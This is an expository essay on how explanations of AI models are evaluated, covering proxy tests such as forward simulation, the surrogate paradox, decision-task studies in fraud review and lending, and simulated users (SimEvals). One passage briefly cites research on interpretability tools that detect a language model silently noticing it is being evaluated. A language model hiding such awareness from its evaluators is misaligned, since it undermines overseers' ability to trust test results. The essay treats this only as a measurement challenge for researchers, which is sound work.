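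Even if people with better surrogate scores have better outcomes, improving the surrogate may not improve the outcome. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* describes the "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment improves a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes, yet does harm. This can happen when something else affects both the surrogate and the outcome. For example, careful people may be better both at predicting an AI and at making decisions. An explanation could then improve everyone's predictions but worsen their decisions by making them too willing to follow the AI.

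### Predicting the AI without deciding well, and the reverse

Amarasinghe and colleagues doubted that predicting a model is either necessary or sufficient for deciding well. Two simple cases show why.

A lender who can predict all 100 of the AI's loan recommendations in the earlier example still doesn't know which 20 are wrong, so being able to predict the model is not enough. Baer and colleagues also point out that an explanation can be wrong about the task even when it describes the model accurately, because the model may have learned a misleading pattern.

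Now suppose the AI is too complicated for the lender to predict, but she knows from a note that it is unreliable for self-employed applicants. The AI is right about 70 of the 80 employees and 10 of the 20 self-employed applicants. She follows it for the employees and judges the self-employed applicants herself, getting 14 of them right. She gets 84 right in total, four more than the AI, so predicting the AI isn't necessary either.

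These cases show that people can have one of the two abilities without the other, but not that they usually do. Forward simulation can still reveal a bad explanation, as an experiment by Baer and colleagues shows. They gave 200 people jagged line charts, which a simulated AI classified by whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. A heatmap marked the stretch, but for some groups the researchers shifted the heatmap so that it covered only part of the stretch.

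| Share of the heatmap in the right place | Correct predictions of the AI |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69% |
| 85% | 62% |
| 70% | 54% |
| 55% | 53% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The test clearly detected the badly misplaced heatmaps, but it didn't show whether the 85% version was worse than the accurate one. It was less reliable as a measure of understanding. In the group with accurate heatmaps, 23 people predicted at least 80% of the AI's answers, but only 12 of them could describe the pattern it used.

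### Changes of task, participants and measure

Critics often blame "simplified tests" for several different changes. A study might replace the task (predicting instead of deciding), the participants (online workers instead of doctors) or the measure (ratings instead of accuracy). If it changes all three and gives the wrong answer, nobody can tell which change was responsible. A few of the earlier experiments allow the changes to be separated:

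| What differed | Comparison | Did the results agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Predicting a model's apartment prices or estimating the real ones | Partly: the best presentation for predicting didn't improve estimates, but the worst was worst for both |
| Participants | Online workers or factory workers checking circuit boards | Yes: heatmaps added 6.3 and 7.7 points |
| Measure | Helpfulness or accuracy in matching documents | No: most people called harmful highlights helpful |
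| Measure | Accuracy or money lost in fraud review | No: analysts had the highest accuracy and the highest losses with LIME |

Replacing the participants distorted the results least, but this is one experiment on a task that anyone could do by comparing two pictures. The same replacement would be riskier if people needed medical knowledge to judge the explanation.

The document-matching experiment also shows that a simplified test can use a task other than forward simulation. Its topic and participants differed from those in real paper reviewing, but participants still scored a point only for making the right choice. Such a test can measure overreliance, which forward simulation can't.

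### Replace the proxies, use them as filters or give them another job

Amarasinghe and colleagues want evaluations to use the real task, real data and the people who normally do the work, with enough participants and the right comparisons to isolate the explanation's effect. Their own fraud study shows how hard it is to do all this at once. It used real payments and measured performance in dollars, but it had only three analysts.

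Recruiting enough fraud analysts is a serious obstacle. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a study needs about 63 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gain, and about 1,600 per group for a one-point gain. Few companies have that many fraud analysts, and the analysts they have are busy. Using real tasks doesn't prevent design problems either, since the two fraud studies used the same analysts and reached different conclusions.

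Chen and Talwalkar therefore defend simplified tests as filters, which researchers would use to drop unpromising explanations before testing the rest on intended users. A filter would only have to work better than the way researchers choose explanations now. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) say in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* that researchers often choose them for their perceived popularity. But a filter can be worse than a random choice if it favours explanations that are merely persuasive, which is a particular risk with user ratings.

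A third view is that some proxies are good tests of something other than decision-making. A developer looking for faults in a model wants to know what it will do and why, so predicting its behaviour is close to the real task. Sometimes no direct test is possible. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gives the example of tools that look inside a language model for signs that it has noticed, but not mentioned, that it is being evaluated, where nobody can check the tool's answer against a known truth.

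The paper therefore proposes a substitute test with answers that researchers can check. A tool explains an unusual response from a model, and researchers test the explanation by changing the prompt and seeing how the model responds. The paper acknowledges that success on this test isn't useful in itself, because anyone with access to the model could run the same check. Success is evidence of a tool's reliability only to the extent that the causes researchers can test by changing prompts resemble the ones they use the tool to find.

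This defence is convincing for tests of whether people or tools understand a model, but it doesn't justify using the same scores to choose explanations for lenders or doctors. The filter view is more relevant to that choice, and it depends on evidence that the filter works.

### Matching the test to the use

Liao and colleagues suggest choosing tests according to what people will use an explanation for. They listed 12 desirable properties of explanations and six uses, such as improving a model, auditing it or making a decision with its help, and asked 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 online workers with investment experience to rate how much each property mattered for each use. The online workers didn't rate the properties for model improvement because most had no experience of it.

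For decisions, the two groups together gave their highest average rating, 4.31 out of 5, to showing how certain the AI is. For audits, they rated faithfulness to the model highest, at 4.66. Completeness averaged 4.28 for audits but only 3.34 for decisions. A researcher could use these ratings as weights, so the same explanation would get a different total score for each use.

Liao and colleagues also point out that forward simulation doesn't test whether an explanation conveys uncertainty. They suggest asking people to judge from the explanation whether a prediction is uncertain. This seems a better proxy for decisions because people need to know when to doubt the AI. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, participants did well when they could see the AI's confidence.

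However, the surveys asked for opinions and didn't test any explanations. A property that people consider important may not improve their decisions, just as an explanation they rate as helpful may not. The surveys suggest plausible properties to test, but they don't validate a proxy.

Chen and Talwalkar's group proposes that researchers first define a concrete use with people who know the field, then select explanations that might suit it, along with alternatives such as showing only the AI's prediction. Finally, they compare these options with intended users, after less expensive tests if necessary.

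The group tried the workflow on fraud review and on matching papers to reviewers. In the fraud project, they went straight to professional analysts. In the matching project, they used the simplified news task and planned to test the highlights that had helped there in a more realistic setting. Neither project first filtered explanations with a simplified test and then checked the selected ones with intended users, so the trials show that the steps can be carried out but not that the filtering is accurate.

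### Simulated users

Chen and colleagues' inexpensive screening method, SimEvals, replaces human participants with a machine-learning model. Researchers give the model the same information a person would see, including the explanation, train it on examples with known answers, and test it on new cases. If the model does better with one explanation than with another, the first probably contains more usable information for the task.

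Chen and colleagues compared simulated users with people on three tasks. The first was forward simulation, with human results taken from Hase and Bansal. For the other two, the researchers recruited 20 people per condition. In one, participants said whether a model's output would rise if a particular feature increased. In the other, they judged whether a model had been trained on faulty data, in which average values replaced missing ones. The table also includes GAM, a type of model that adds up a separate effect for each feature, so people can inspect each one.

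| Task | Information shown | Simulated user | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 94% | 82% |
| | Rule | 89% | 76% |
| | No explanation | 82% | 71% |
| Predict the effect of a change | LIME | 95% | 69% |
| | SHAP | 53% | 41% |
| | GAM | 54% | 46% |
| | No explanation | 56% | 49% |
| Detect faulty data | SHAP | 100% | 67% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64% |
| | LIME | 76% | 48% |
| | Prediction only | 67% | 41% |

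The simulated users were much more accurate than people, but they identified the same leading explanations. If they had picked at random, they would have had a one in three chance of choosing LIME on the first task, one in four on the second, and one in six of choosing both SHAP and GAM on the third, or one in 72 of getting all three tasks right. This is encouraging, although Chen and colleagues already knew the human results for the first task and left out the methods that Hase and Bansal had designed.

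LIME did best on two tasks but little better than the prediction alone on the third, so a single ranking for all uses would have been misleading. This supports Liao and colleagues' argument that the test should match the use. But all three tasks were about a model, so the results don't show that simulated users can predict decisions about loans or patients.

Martin and colleagues tried SimEvals on an actual decision, using payments from the second fraud study. Neither the simulated analysts nor the real ones did significantly better with any explanation than with the model's score alone. Martin and colleagues see this as initial evidence for SimEvals, but it is weak because, with 500 payments per test, a simulation could easily have missed a real difference and appeared to agree with the analysts.

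The rankings agreed less well. The simulated analysts lost the least money with TreeInterpreter, then SHAP, then the score alone, while the real analysts had the opposite order. Both lost the most with LIME, but the payments in that condition were probably harder to judge. The simulated analysts were also no better than the fraud model's own score at predicting which payments the real analysts would call fraudulent.

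SimEvals are also likely to work better for questions about a model than for decision tasks, because an explanation can tell a simulated user something new about how the model works. Guo, Ustun and Hullman showed that an explanation gives an ideal reasoner no new information in a decision task, so any gain there depends on the simulated user's limitations, which may not resemble a person's.

### Choosing a test

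The evidence supports using forward simulation when the aim is to help people predict or debug a model. When the aim is to improve decisions, a simplified decision task with known answers is the better simplified test. It should include an AI-only baseline and report results separately for cases where the AI is right and where it is wrong. It should also keep rare cases as rare as they are in practice, or adjust the results for the difference, and weight errors by their seriousness.

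Before recruiting anyone, researchers can check whether the task leaves room for improvement. Guo, Ustun and Hullman recommend starting with the theoretic value, the most that anyone could gain from the input. In their example of decisions based on chest X-rays and patient records, the input raised the score by about a quarter. If the figure is close to zero, researchers would learn little about the explanation from a failed experiment.

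Online participants are a reasonable choice when the task needs no special knowledge. When it does, researchers should test only a few promising explanations with experts, and recruit enough experts to detect a worthwhile gain. Using a simplified test to remove explanations that clearly do badly is safer than using it to pick a winner from several close scores. Ratings can help researchers find confusing displays, but shouldn't be used to choose which explanation goes forward.

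Researchers could also report proxy and decision scores for the same explanations, so that each new study helps test whether the proxies are valid. They would need to repeat common designs, which they seldom do now. In *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly), a report on a 2025 seminar about reusable experiments, Tintarev notes how few replications the field has. Speith found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explainable AI in 160 publications. Repeating a few designs with many explanations would do more to show which simplified tests predict decisions than proposing another property.
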